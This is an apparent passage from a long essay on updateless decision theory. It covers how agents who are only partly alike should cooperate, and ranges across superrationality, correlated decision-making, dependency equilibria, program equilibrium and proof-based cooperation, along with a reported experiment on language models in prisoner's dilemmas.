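The defender of UDT agreed that something odd remained, and thought it could arise without clones, predictions or memory loss. Ten selfish people go to sleep. An experimenter wakes one at random and offers a choice of two buttons. Button 1 gives that person a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. Button 2 gives them a candy bar, and the experimenter then wakes the other nine in separate rooms. They see the same two buttons, but for them button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Everybody knows these rules in advance, and nobody can tell whether they were the first to wake.

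Suppose the candy bar is worth 1 and a shock is worth −1. If all ten would press button 1, there is one shock, an average of −0.1 per person. If they would all press button 2, there is one candy bar and nine shocks, an average of −0.8. So UDT recommends button 1.

A person who presses button 1 knows that they were the first, because nobody else will get a choice, and that button 2 would have given them a candy bar. But if everyone's policy is to press button 2, a person who has just woken has a 90% chance of being one of the other nine. For that person alone, switching to button 1 would raise the expected result from −0.8 to −0.1. As with the Evil Genie, choosing either option makes the other look better.

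People who can randomise can get rid of the regret, but this doesn't give them the best result. If everyone presses button 2 with probability *p*, each person expects

> 0.1 × (2p − 1) − 0.9p²

before the experiment. When *p* is 2/9, the buttons look equally good to anyone who wakes, so nobody has a reason to switch. But their expected result is −0.1, no better than if they all just pressed button 1. The best value of *p* is 1/9, which gives about −0.089, and at that value a selfish person who wakes up would rather press button 2 for certain. A policy that nobody regrets can therefore be worse for everyone than one they do regret.

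Leong objected that ten strangers might not all choose alike, so pressing button 1 wouldn't prove that a person was the first to wake. The strangers would need to be something like semi-clones. The defender accepted this and compared the game to a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, which *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* also leaves out. The defender said UDT "still kinda works" for selfish people who decide alike, but its recommendation is no longer an equilibrium.

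### Who fixes the weights?

When Leong asked what justified counting every hitchhiker, the commenter who had proposed the two tests appealed to reflective consistency, which had also been used to defend the ancestry test. Leong wanted to know whether this argument covers only agents who were once in identical situations, or also those in equivalent ones (such as people who wake in rooms that differ only in colour), or even agents whose experiences were never remotely alike.

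For the hitchhiker, the answer doesn't matter much. The same traveller sits in the desert in all 100 worlds, wants to survive, and doesn't know which world is real. The argument also works for the clones of someone who knew about the experiment and cared about everyone who would wake up from it.

It doesn't work for semi-clones who have had different memories from the first moment they existed. They have no earlier self who could have set the weights, and each of them, if selfish, would set them differently. The commenter was confident about the Catastrophe Button only if the three people are clones, and agreed that the case for UDT is weaker if they are semi-clones. Leong asked whether this uncertainty shows that UDT is under-defined. Armstrong's principle about identical agents doesn't cover semi-clones either.

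In his post, Leong considers two more drastic responses. One is to give up the ordinary idea of personal identity. If you have no more reason to care about your own future experiences than about anyone else's, it no longer matters which people might be *you*. You add up or average everyone's welfare, so nobody joins or leaves the set when they walk into a town or a red room. Leong notes that this would be a radical change for most people.

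It is also more than the problem requires. Someone can value one particular traveller a thousand times as much as the rest and still rank every policy consistently, as long as the favoured traveller is the same whoever is asking. The difficulty comes from caring about "whoever I turn out to be", because that description picks out different people under different options. But most people think about their own interests this way, so even the milder change of fixing which person they favour is a large one.

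Leong leaned towards the other response, that a "best decision" exists only when the reference class is fixed. On this view, the imperfect hitchhiker problem has no real answer, and UDT would need significant changes. The view fits the feeling that neither choice is satisfactory in the Evil Genie problem, where all three of Leong's averaging rules recommend the eggs and none removes the regret.

Leong's claim that a problem has no best answer when the choice changes the reference class seems too strong, partly because he also argues that nearly every decision changes it. If he is right about that, there is also no best answer to whether you should start a diary, or have tea instead of coffee. He could say that tiny changes to the class don't matter, but then he would need a way to measure how much a change matters, and weights are the obvious candidate. The hitchhiker in the desert also has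 an excellent reason to become someone who pays, so it would be strange to say that their problem has no answer.

I think Leong's argument is stronger for selfish semi-clones who never had a common past. In the hundred rooms, A is best if each of the other 99 people counts for less than about 5%, and B is best if they count for more. The problem description gives no reason to choose a weight above or below that threshold, and UDT can't determine the weight either.

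## Agents who are only partly alike

A semi-clone always makes the same choice as you in the problems that matter. Most similar agents match less consistently. For example, two AIs with slightly different settings, or two people who have read the same books on decision theory, will usually but not always decide alike. One way to model such agents is to replace the yes-or-no link with a probability *p* that the other agent acts as you do.

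### How alike is alike enough

Call the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma T for defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S for cooperating against a defector, where T > R > P > S. The psychologists Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, compare the two options like this:

> Cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
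>
> Defecting: pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating is better when

> p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. If *p* is 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P, but its value depends on the payoffs. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to 62.5%. Somebody who matches you two times in three is similar enough to justify cooperating in that game but not in the original one. Fischer and Savranevski also let pairs of strangers meet briefly before playing several games once each. How similar the players thought they were, together with the payoffs, predicted what they chose.

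The formula assumes that *p* is the same whether you cooperate or defect. More generally, if the other agent cooperates with probability *x* when you cooperate and *y* when you defect, then cooperating is worth 3*x* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*y*. The 5/7 threshold comes from setting *x* to *p* and *y* to 1 − *p*.

A record of past agreement doesn't establish this. Suppose two people each cooperate 97.5% of the time for unrelated reasons. They match in about 95% of games, but *x* and *y* are both 0.975, so defecting is worth 4.9 and cooperating about 2.9. The better choice depends on how often the other person would defect in the rare cases where you do.

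It also matters what the other agent does when it *doesn't* follow you. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, start from a plan that both agents share. If one of them considers switching to a different plan, the other makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keeps to the old plan. This gives lower thresholds than the formula above:

| If the other agent doesn't follow you, it | Probability of following needed for cooperation |
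| --- | --- |
| does the opposite | 5/7 |
| defects anyway | 1/3 |
| cooperates anyway | 1/2 |

If *b* is 0.4, agents who both plan to defect would gain by switching to cooperating, which is worth 1.2 instead of 1, but agents who both plan to cooperate would gain by switching to defecting, which is worth 3.4 instead of 3. Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which no agent gains by switching in this way. It is the same as a Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0 and requires the best shared strategy when *b* is 1, but for values in between, some games have no such equilibrium.

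### A row of near neighbours

A threshold gives a definite answer for any two agents, but it doesn't divide them into groups. Suppose a row of agents each match their neighbour with probability 0.95, and each mismatch is independent of the others. Two agents further apart match if there is an even number of mismatches between them. For agents *n* steps apart, the probability of this is

> 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

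| Steps apart | Probability of matching | Cooperating | Defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.0% | 2.85 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 82.8% | 2.48 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 71.5% | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 69.4% | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 1.68 | 2.76 |

Agents eight steps apart have only barely enough reason to cooperate, and agents nine steps apart should defect. So agent 1 is similar enough to agent 9 to cooperate with it, and agent 9 is similar enough to agent 10, but agent 1 isn't similar enough to agent 10.

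No division into separate sets fits this case. Wherever we cut the row, we separate two neighbours who match 95% of the time. But any set of more than nine consecutive agents includes some who should defect against each other. The transitive closure would link the whole row, however long it is. In a row of 100, the agents at the two ends match with a probability of about 50.0015%. If one of them relied on the closure and cooperated with the other, it could expect a payoff of 1.5, compared with 3 for defecting.

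### The same reasoning, the same answer

The idea of cooperating with agents who think alike is older than UDT. Douglas Hofstadter named it *superrationality* in a 1983 column in *Scientific American*. He argued that ideal reasoners in the same situation must reach the same conclusion if they rely on reasoning alone. They will therefore all defect or all cooperate, and they should cooperate because they do better if they all do.

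Hofstadter compared this to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. They all get 39 because they work out the answer rather than choose it. As *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) points out, this reasoning drops the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that each player decides independently of the others, but it doesn't require any player to *cause* another's choice.

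*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) turns the idea into a rule for games, which is to pick the best of the outcomes in which everyone uses the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual cooperation. The rule always gives an answer in symmetric games, where swapping the players changes nothing. It gives no answer when a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, because they disagree about which shared choice is best.

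Agents can use the same strategy and still act differently. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a person wins $1 million if they are the only one in the group to send in a letter. If everybody sends one or nobody does, nobody wins. Superrational players should therefore each send a letter with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the group. With 20 people, there is about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

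In this kind of superrationality, a player still either belongs to the group of ideal reasoners or doesn't. Tohmé and Viglizzo use an equivalence relation even when the players' possible beliefs come from different sets. Applying the idea to real people requires specifying what happens when they are only roughly alike.

### Beyond close copies

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with the similarity of agents' decision procedures, because people rarely have an authority to assure them that they are all perfectly rational. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people each choose between giving every other player $2 and keeping $5. If they all give, each gets $38, and if they all keep, each gets $5. He argues that even players who are only near-copies of each other should give. Differences such as a forgotten childhood memory or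 greater skill at basketball don't matter unless they affect the players' reasoning.

Giving can be the right choice in this game even when the correlation is quite weak. If your giving raises each of the other 19 players' chances of giving by *d*, you gain 38*d* dollars on average and lose 5 dollars, so you should give when *d* is above about 13 percentage points. The threshold in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is about 43 points, which is the difference between *x* and *y* when *p* is 5/7. With a billion other players in this game, a *d* of a few billionths would be enough.

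Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth are usually similar enough for superrationality to matter much, so he applies it to the whole universe, or to many universes. If the universe is large enough, it contains vast numbers of distant agents whose decisions are slightly correlated with ours. If our cooperating is evidence that raises the probability of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion agents, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. This idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might reduce it slightly less in order to create something distant agents value much more, such as art, because doing so is evidence that those agents will help to reduce suffering where they are.

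One objection is that our decisions might be correlated only with those of very close copies, who would mostly share our goals already and so have little to trade with us. Oesterheld doubts this, because agents with very different minds and values can use the same decision theory. But that shows only that such agents could decide alike. Two people can both accept superrationality and still defect against each other if each thinks the other isn't similar enough.

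Oesterheld's account of reasons limits the correlation further. If you do something only for a certain reason, your choice is no evidence about what agents who don't know or care about that reason will do. Cooperating on superrational grounds is therefore no evidence that 19 people who laugh at superrationality will cooperate. A player called Dennis also can't get everyone to adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because the others don't share his reason for liking it. A player called Dana would be equally drawn to a rule that exempts Dana.

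Information can also destroy a correlation. In another of his examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the game tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will keep their money. Your choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so you might as well keep your $5. But the postal worker tells everyone something similar, which is why nearly all of them keep their money. An updateless agent uses the correlation from before the conversation, so it gives its money. UDT should therefore use the *p* from before the agent learnt anything about the others, though people disagree about how far back to go.

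### Agents who do the opposite

A correlation could in principle be negative, so that your cooperating makes others more likely to defect, but Oesterheld thinks this is rare. If you learnt that a randomly chosen agent in the universe had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. Some agents might reason as you do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them.

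There is also a mathematical limit on how much the decisions in a group can tend to differ from one another. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob the opposite of Carol, then Ann and Carol always do the same. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the covariance of two agents' decisions is positive when they tend to match and negative when they tend to differ. Averaged over all pairs among *n* agents, the covariance can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). The lower limit holds because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. That limit is −1/4 for two agents but only −1/4,000 for 1,001.

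This means that agents who are reliably your opposites can't be typical in a large population, though there could still be a few. That gives some support to ignoring them if you have no particular reason to think you are unusual.

An agent might try to create a negative correlation by rewriting itself to do the opposite of everyone else, so that it defects while they cooperate. Oesterheld replies that the new program will defect only if the others cooperate. If the agent isn't already correlated with the others, rewriting itself gives it no influence over them. If it is, its choice to rewrite itself is evidence that they will rewrite themselves too.

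### Taking the correlation as given

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, formally models this kind of cooperation. He sets aside what makes two agents' decisions depend on each other and starts from a shared belief about which combinations of actions the players will take. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a *dependency equilibrium*, which is roughly a belief under which every action a player might take is at least as good as the alternatives, given what that action implies about the other players' actions.

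Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. Suppose both players are nearly certain that they will both cooperate, and think that if either defects, the other will too. Each then expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. (Treutlein lets the chance of defection shrink towards zero, because one can't work out what an action implies if its probability is zero.) Mutual defection also qualifies, since every Nash equilibrium does. So does any combination of definite actions that leaves every player at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium would.

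The model therefore shows that cooperation is consistent with a certain belief, but not that the belief is right. Whether it is right depends on what else would be true if an agent took an action that no agent will actually take. Drescher's two world programs, P and P1, differ on the same point.

Having more players favors cooperation here too. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player has one of two sets of values, with equal probability. Cooperating produces 2 units of value for players of both kinds, while defecting produces 3 for the player's own kind and nothing for the other. Even if all the players act alike, defecting is better when there is only one other player, because its expected value is 4.5, compared with 4 for cooperating. With ten others, cooperating is better, with an expected value of 22 compared with 18 for defecting.

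Treutlein divides players into cooperators, whose decisions depend on each other, and the rest, who decide independently of them. The boundary between the groups is sharp, and Treutlein represents agents who are only somewhat alike by letting a player be unsure which group another player belongs to.

The same approach works for the row. Two neighbours match 95% of the time if there is a 90% chance that they decide as one and a 10% chance that their choices are unrelated, since unrelated agents still match half the time. Suppose each gap between neighbours has a 10% chance of being a break, and all the agents between one break and the next make a single choice. Two agents *n* steps apart are then in the same group with probability 0.9ⁿ, which gives exactly the earlier formula.

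So a set of possible divisions, with a probability for each, fits the row even though no single division does. This is like applying the tests for ancestry and shared goals separately in each possible history. But this approach assumes there is a fact about where the breaks are, which may be hard to specify for two AIs with slightly different settings. It also can't represent agents who tend to do the opposite of each other, because unrelated agents match half the time and linked agents always match.

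### When believing in a link makes it true

A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. An example is the belief that both players in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice. Armstrong also uses such linkings to connect agents who differ, as long as their differences don't change what they do once they believe the linking.

His example is the pair of Beauties who raise money for a cause and would pay up to £2/3 for the coupon. Each now also has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes it worth 5p more to her. Assuming that they will decide alike makes them do so at prices below £2/3, where both buy whether or not they like the colour, and at prices above about 72p, where both refuse.

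At prices in between, assuming that they decide alike could lead a Beauty who likes the colour to buy and one who doesn't to refuse, so they can't rely on that assumption. Without it, each considers only her own purchase, expects to lose money, and refuses. They therefore make the same decision, but only because neither assumed that they would.

Armstrong leaves out links that are likely but not certain. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents believe that they will match with probability 80%, they both cooperate. If they both put the probability at 60%, they both defect. They are certain to match in either case, so their shared estimate was too low. A probability between one half and one makes sense only if they don't know something about each other, such as whether the other has made the same estimate.

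Even a small disagreement about that estimate can hurt the agent who cooperates. If one agent puts the probability at 73% and the other at 70%, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 5. For agents eight steps apart in the row, the probability is above the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so they would have to measure their similarity very precisely to cooperate safely.

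*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids some of this by giving both agents the same measurement, a single number that shows how similar they are. The paper proves that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting the agents read each other's source code. The number depends on the policies they have adopted, so an agent that switches to always defecting also changes what the other agent sees.

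### A shared origin or the same solution

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes two ways agents can come to resemble each other. They can share a creation process, like AIs built on the same base model or animals with the same genes, or they can arrive separately at similar solutions to a similar task.

The ancestry test covers only some of the agents with a shared origin. Two AIs built on one base model may be very similar, but the test links them only if that model was already an agent that could have chosen a policy for both. The test also misses agents that become alike independently. If two companies separately build bargaining programs that discover the same method, the programs may decide alike although they have no common ancestor. Agents with a common ancestor may also decide differently, for example if Twinky or her clone converts to causal decision theory.

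A shared origin is therefore one possible reason to expect similar decisions, and it becomes a weaker reason as the agents' lives diverge. An ancestor's wishes instead specify what policy the descendants ought to follow, which degrees of correlation don't capture.

The paper measures both kinds of similarity by *mutual information*, or how much knowing one agent's policy tells you about the other's. Another version uses how much shorter a joint description of two programs is than two separate ones. The measure is symmetric, but sharing some mutual information isn't transitive. If Ann's policy depends on one coin, Carol's on another, and Bob's on both, then Bob's policy shares information with Ann's and with Carol's, but Ann's and Carol's share none with each other.

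Mutual information also doesn't determine whether you should cooperate. An agent that always does the opposite of what you do has as much mutual information with you as one that always does the same. A rule that linked agents with *any* mutual information would also include far too much. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if an agent's prior favours worlds with short descriptions, there is always some mutual information between its own policy and its environment.

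Experiments suggest that AI agents can easily misjudge the evidence. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of trials, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of concern for the other player.

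The source of the score made little difference to the models. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it was based on a particular test, such as questions about Newcomb's problem, a personality questionnaire, or sequences of random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated a score from coin tosses as mostly meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Two agents that agree about coin tosses have learnt nothing about whether they will agree about cooperating. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models cooperated according to whether they expected the other to reason as they did, not whether it was the same model. Similar reasoning is the better guide, since one model can reason very differently under different instructions.

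### Losing the common policy

Using degrees of correlation removes the jump at certainty that made the ancestry test so costly. An agent that is 99% likely to match another can act almost exactly as it would with a perfect copy. The sum that UDT maximises then needs another term for what the other agents do:

> EU(π) = Σ P(w) × P(σ | π, w) × U(w, π, σ), summed over all w and σ

Here σ stands for the other agents' policies, and P(σ | π, w) is the probability that they follow σ in world *w* if this agent follows π. For perfectly linked agents, σ is certain to be the same as π, and the formula reduces to the original one.

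But the agents no longer choose one policy together. Each has its own probabilities for the others, so each solves a slightly different problem. Suppose 21 agents stand in a row like the earlier one, and each must choose a single action against a random opponent from the rest of the row. The agent in the middle matches its opponent with an average probability of 79%, so it should cooperate. The agents at the two ends are further from most of the others, so their average is just under 70% and they should defect. Everyone else should cooperate, although cooperating is only barely better for the agents next to the ends.

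But if all the agents can work this out, those next to the ends know that the end agents will defect. Given that, cooperating is worth 1.92 to each of them and defecting is worth 2.04, so they defect too. The next agents in have an even stronger reason to defect, and this continues to the middle until all 21 agents defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

The underlying difficulty, according to Treutlein, is that agents can't neatly separate working out their beliefs about each other from making their choices. The 95% figure was supposed to be an input to the calculation, but the calculation itself gave neighbours different reasons to act. An updateless agent could try to prevent this as in the postal worker case, by ignoring what it has worked out and following the policy that would have been best for the whole row. But then an agent at one end has to trust the agent at the other end to follow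 it too, even though the probability that they match is only 56%.

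## When there are several separate sets of linked agents

Separate sets of agents may still have to deal with each other, even when the boundaries between them are clear. In the discussion of *Decision Theory with F@#!ed-Up Reference Classes*, the commenter who proposed the tests for shared goals and common ancestry left such problems to game theory, because UDT handles only one reference class.

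Agents using UDT choose the policy with the highest value, which they calculate by assuming that all the linked agents follow the policy and that the rest of the world responds in a definite way, as Omega does. But if the rest of the world contains a second set of agents who are also choosing a policy, their choice depends on what they expect from the first set, so neither set can finish its calculation without knowing the result of the other's.

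### Two families of clones

Suppose one machine makes ten clones of Ann and another makes ten clones of Bob, a stranger to her. Each Ann plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a Bob, with the payoffs used so far (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). All twenty are selfish, but no Ann plays another Ann, so the policy that is best for one Ann is best for all ten.

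| How we sort the players | What they compare | Choice | Payoff for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sets | Each family's two actions, given what the other family does | All defect | 1 |
| One set | Four ways of giving an action to each family | All cooperate | 3 |

The people and the payoffs are the same in both rows. With two sets, each family acts as one player and defects, as two unlinked strangers would. With one set, the four policies total 6, 5, 5 and 2 for each pair, so cooperation is best.

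The tests for shared goals and common ancestry give two sets. Someone who thinks Ann and Bob run the same decision program, with their memories as data, would count only one set.

A single set also needs weights for its members' payoffs. If a Bob's payoff counts *w* times as much as an Ann's, universal cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w*, while having the Anns defect against cooperating Bobs is worth 5. Cooperation is better only if *w* is above 2/3. For cooperation to also beat having the Bobs defect against cooperating Anns, *w* must be below 3/2. Outside this range, the best joint policy has one family defect while the other cooperates and gets nothing.

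### When neither family has a safe choice

Separate families at least know what to do in this game, because defecting is better whatever the other family does. Now suppose that an organiser pairs the twenty people at random, without telling them whether their opponent is an Ann or a Bob. Nobody can randomise, so each family still does the same thing throughout. A player meets a member of their own family with probability 9/19 and a member of the other with probability 10/19. The average payoffs, with the Anns' first, are:

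| | Bobs cooperate | Bobs defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Anns cooperate** | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.42, 3.11 |
| **Anns defect** | 3.11, 1.42 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It has two equilibria, and in each one family cooperates while the other defects. The Anns and the Bobs prefer different ones. UDT gives a family's best reply to anything the other family might do, but it has no way to select an equilibrium or determine who should get the larger share.

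Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the idea of UDT fails in problems like this. UDT does well against opponents who observe its policy and then respond. If the Bobs do that, the Anns can commit to a policy of defecting, the Bobs will cooperate to avoid something worse, and the Anns get 3.11. But if the Bobs also follow UDT, they will want to commit first. Demski compares the result to two people writing their decisions on slips of paper with "no peeking", which is a poor way to coordinate.

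Trying to commit earlier makes matters worse. Choosing a complete policy is harder than choosing one action, and a family that rushes has less time to think about the choice. If both families rush to commit to defecting, everyone gets a payoff of 1.

In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they play repeatedly, or imagine doing so, until each learns what to expect from the other. But repetition lets players reward and punish each other, which makes many more outcomes stable, including very bad ones. A UDT agent also tries to choose before it learns anything, so it can't easily use this experience. The families can't solve the problem by each reasoning from a point before they knew who they were, either. A single agent can assume that all its instances start from the same prior, but Demski sees no reason why two separate agents should.

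One exchange in the comments shows that thinking *more* can also be a disadvantage. A participant defined a version of UDT that takes whichever action it can prove guarantees the most utility. Another asked how a human should play Chicken against such a program if it could simulate the human's decision. The human should drive straight, because the program will prove that they won't swerve and will then swerve itself. The first participant eventually agreed. The user cousin_it concluded that multiplayer games have no best player, since the best way to play depends on who else is playing. For example, a family that always defects does well against one that gives way and badly against one like itself.

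### Better equilibria and fair shares

The discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* considered giving the choice to an oracle. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device for finding out what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Players who maximise expected utility using its answers reach a Nash equilibrium. A *cooperative oracle* is meant to steer them towards one of the better equilibria, where switching to another equilibrium could not help one player without hurting another.

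This doesn't help in the families' first game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the random-pairing game, both equilibria meet the standard, so choosing between the Anns and the Bobs requires something else. The post's author had lost interest in oracles for a related reason. An oracle could get players out of mutual defection only if it had a "will of its own" that pulled them towards better outcomes, and the author regarded this as a solution imposed from above.

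The author instead wanted to mark where decision theory ends, and left the prisoner's dilemma to a theory of bargaining. The post suggests one small extension, to groups that can jointly guarantee every member their highest possible payoff. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and one wants the meat while the other wants the antlers. Their utility functions differ, but hunting the stag is best for both. The two families don't qualify, because each gets its highest payoff only when the other does badly.

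### Predicting each other

Participants in the early discussions of UDT distinguished two ways agents' decisions could become linked. The agents could use the same source code, or they could predict each other. One participant argued that prediction was more general. If Ann models Bob, and her model of Bob includes his model of her, she encounters her own decision again even if Bob is nothing like her. Another replied that he didn't see how this could work and asked for a demonstration.

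It is easiest to see how this could work when only one family predicts the other. Suppose the Bobs can predict the Anns perfectly and have a policy of copying their move. If the Anns know this, they compare 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperate. In the Anns' world program, the line for the Bobs' move now calls the Anns' own program. This changes who is linked, because the Bobs no longer choose separately in this game. But if both families try to copy each other, each simulation starts another and neither family ever decides.

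Two causal decision theorists who predict each other perfectly in a prisoner's dilemma will still both defect, so accurate prediction isn't enough by itself for cooperation. LessWrong's reference article *Acausal Trade*, on cooperation between agents who can't affect each other, suggests that it may be enough to know that the other agent is a powerful optimiser and what it wants. Its argument is close to Hofstadter's for superrationality, and both depend on the assumption that the players will reason alike, which the Anns and the Bobs can't take for granted.

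The families may also have no way to discover that a prediction was wrong. Suppose the Anns consider committing to cooperate with anyone who makes the same commitment, but decide against it because they predict that the Bobs would see it as a trick. In fact, the Bobs would have made the same commitment. Since the Anns never make theirs, neither family learns that the prediction was wrong, and they may miss the same opportunity again.

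### Letting programs read each other

In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, recorded in 2026, Oesterheld discusses a more exact form of mutual prediction, in which each player submits a program to play for them and each program can read the other's source code before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Oesterheld sees this as a model of what could happen when people hand decisions to AI systems, for example if a charity publishes the code of a system that manages its donations.

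Suppose the original Ann and the original Bob each submit one program for all their clones. The simplest cooperative program, which several researchers discovered separately from the 1980s onwards, does this:

```
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If Ann and Bob both submit it, everyone gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and the Bobs get at most 1, so Bob has no reason to change. Neither founder needs to trust the other's goals or character.

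But the programs have to match exactly. Both defect if one has an extra space, or if one words the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Founders who can talk beforehand can agree on the text, but those who write long programs independently are unlikely to produce the same one. Looser checks of the text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words but defected.

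### Proofs and simulations

Later programs base their choice on what the opponent will *do*. One version searches for a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, the opponent will cooperate", and cooperates if it finds one. The proof is trivial when the program plays against a copy of itself, because both halves of the statement describe the same behaviour. Extra spaces in the copy's code don't prevent cooperation, since it is easy to prove that they have no effect.

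Barasz, LaVictoire and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can also prove S, and the programs find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works if each program searches only for proofs up to some length, provided the limits are high enough. The two limits can differ.

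The result depends on what the designer tells the program to look for. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, the same reasoning makes both programs defect. Demski also notes that the calculation behind these programs resembles a repeated game in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Even a program that relies on logic may therefore be doing something like learning from imagined earlier rounds.

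Oesterheld's own solution uses simulation. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result would never finish against another program like itself. His program therefore cooperates without simulating with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, they run nested simulations until one cooperates without simulating, and each program above it then copies that result. If ε is 1%, this takes about a hundred steps on average. A program that always defects gets a payoff of about 1.04 against it, while one that cooperates gets 3.

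Ann and Bob don't have to choose the same approach. Suppose Ann submits the program that looks for a proof of "if this program cooperates, the opponent will cooperate", and Bob submits the simulator. Bob's program either cooperates without simulating Ann's program or copies its move. The statement is therefore easy to prove, so both programs cooperate.

These programs also cooperate with opponents that would have cooperated anyway. Against a program that always cooperates, they get 3 when they could have got 5 by defecting. To avoid this, a program must determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, which may require reasoning about an action it will never take. One alternative is to check whether the opponent cooperates with a program that always defects. This identifies the most naive opponents, but Filan objects that it only tests how the opponent treats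 another program.

With three families, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations almost doubles at every level and they may never all finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer fix this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth. The method works best if the real players also share a source of randomness. Otherwise the Anns may simulate a past in which the third family cheated, while the Bobs simulate one in which it behaved well. If both must act together to punish the third family, its cheating may then go unpunished.

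### Too many agreements

Exact-copy programs can enforce mutual cooperation, but they can enforce many other deals too. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. With the payoffs here, if the Anns always cooperate and the Bobs cooperate with probability *q*, the averages are:

| How often the Bobs cooperate | Anns get | Bobs get |
| --- | --- | --- |
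| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 3.80 |
| 33⅓% | 1.00 | 4.33 |

The Anns do at least as well in every row as they would if everyone defected, so a program that defects unless they comply can enforce any of these deals. The same is true with the families' roles reversed. If Ann and Bob each submit a program that requires 3.80 for their own clones, neither program finds the code it checks for, and everyone gets 1.

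Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the result that so many outcomes can be stable, though game theorists often welcome it. Many of these outcomes are bad for somebody, and having more stable outcomes makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. He suggests that giving programs less information about each other might reduce the number of equilibria.

It is less clear whether programs that read each other belong to one reference class. Ann's proof-based program and Bob's simulator look linked, because the output of Bob's depends on the output of Ann's. But Ann and Bob chose the programs separately. Bob could have submitted a program that defects, and Ann's code would have been the same, although it would have behaved differently. He didn't because each of his clones would have received 2 less. An exact copy of an agent, facing the same choice with the same input, has no such alternative.

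So program equilibrium links the programs once they are running, but not the people who choose them. Those people are separate players with a good way to enforce an agreement. The programs also needn't follow UDT or any other theory of rational choice, since the exact-copy program never compares payoffs.

### Sharing a smaller decision-maker

Another approach asks which part of an agent makes the decision. *Notes on "Can You Control the Past"* distinguishes a whole person from "The Algorithm", the much smaller procedure that handles a simple problem such as Newcomb's. A predictor may have run The Algorithm in the past, even though it couldn't have reproduced a whole person with experiences such as feeling the wind on their face. The author therefore thinks of themselves as a person wrapped around The Algorithm, and says that The Algorithm, not the whole person, affects what the predictor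 does.

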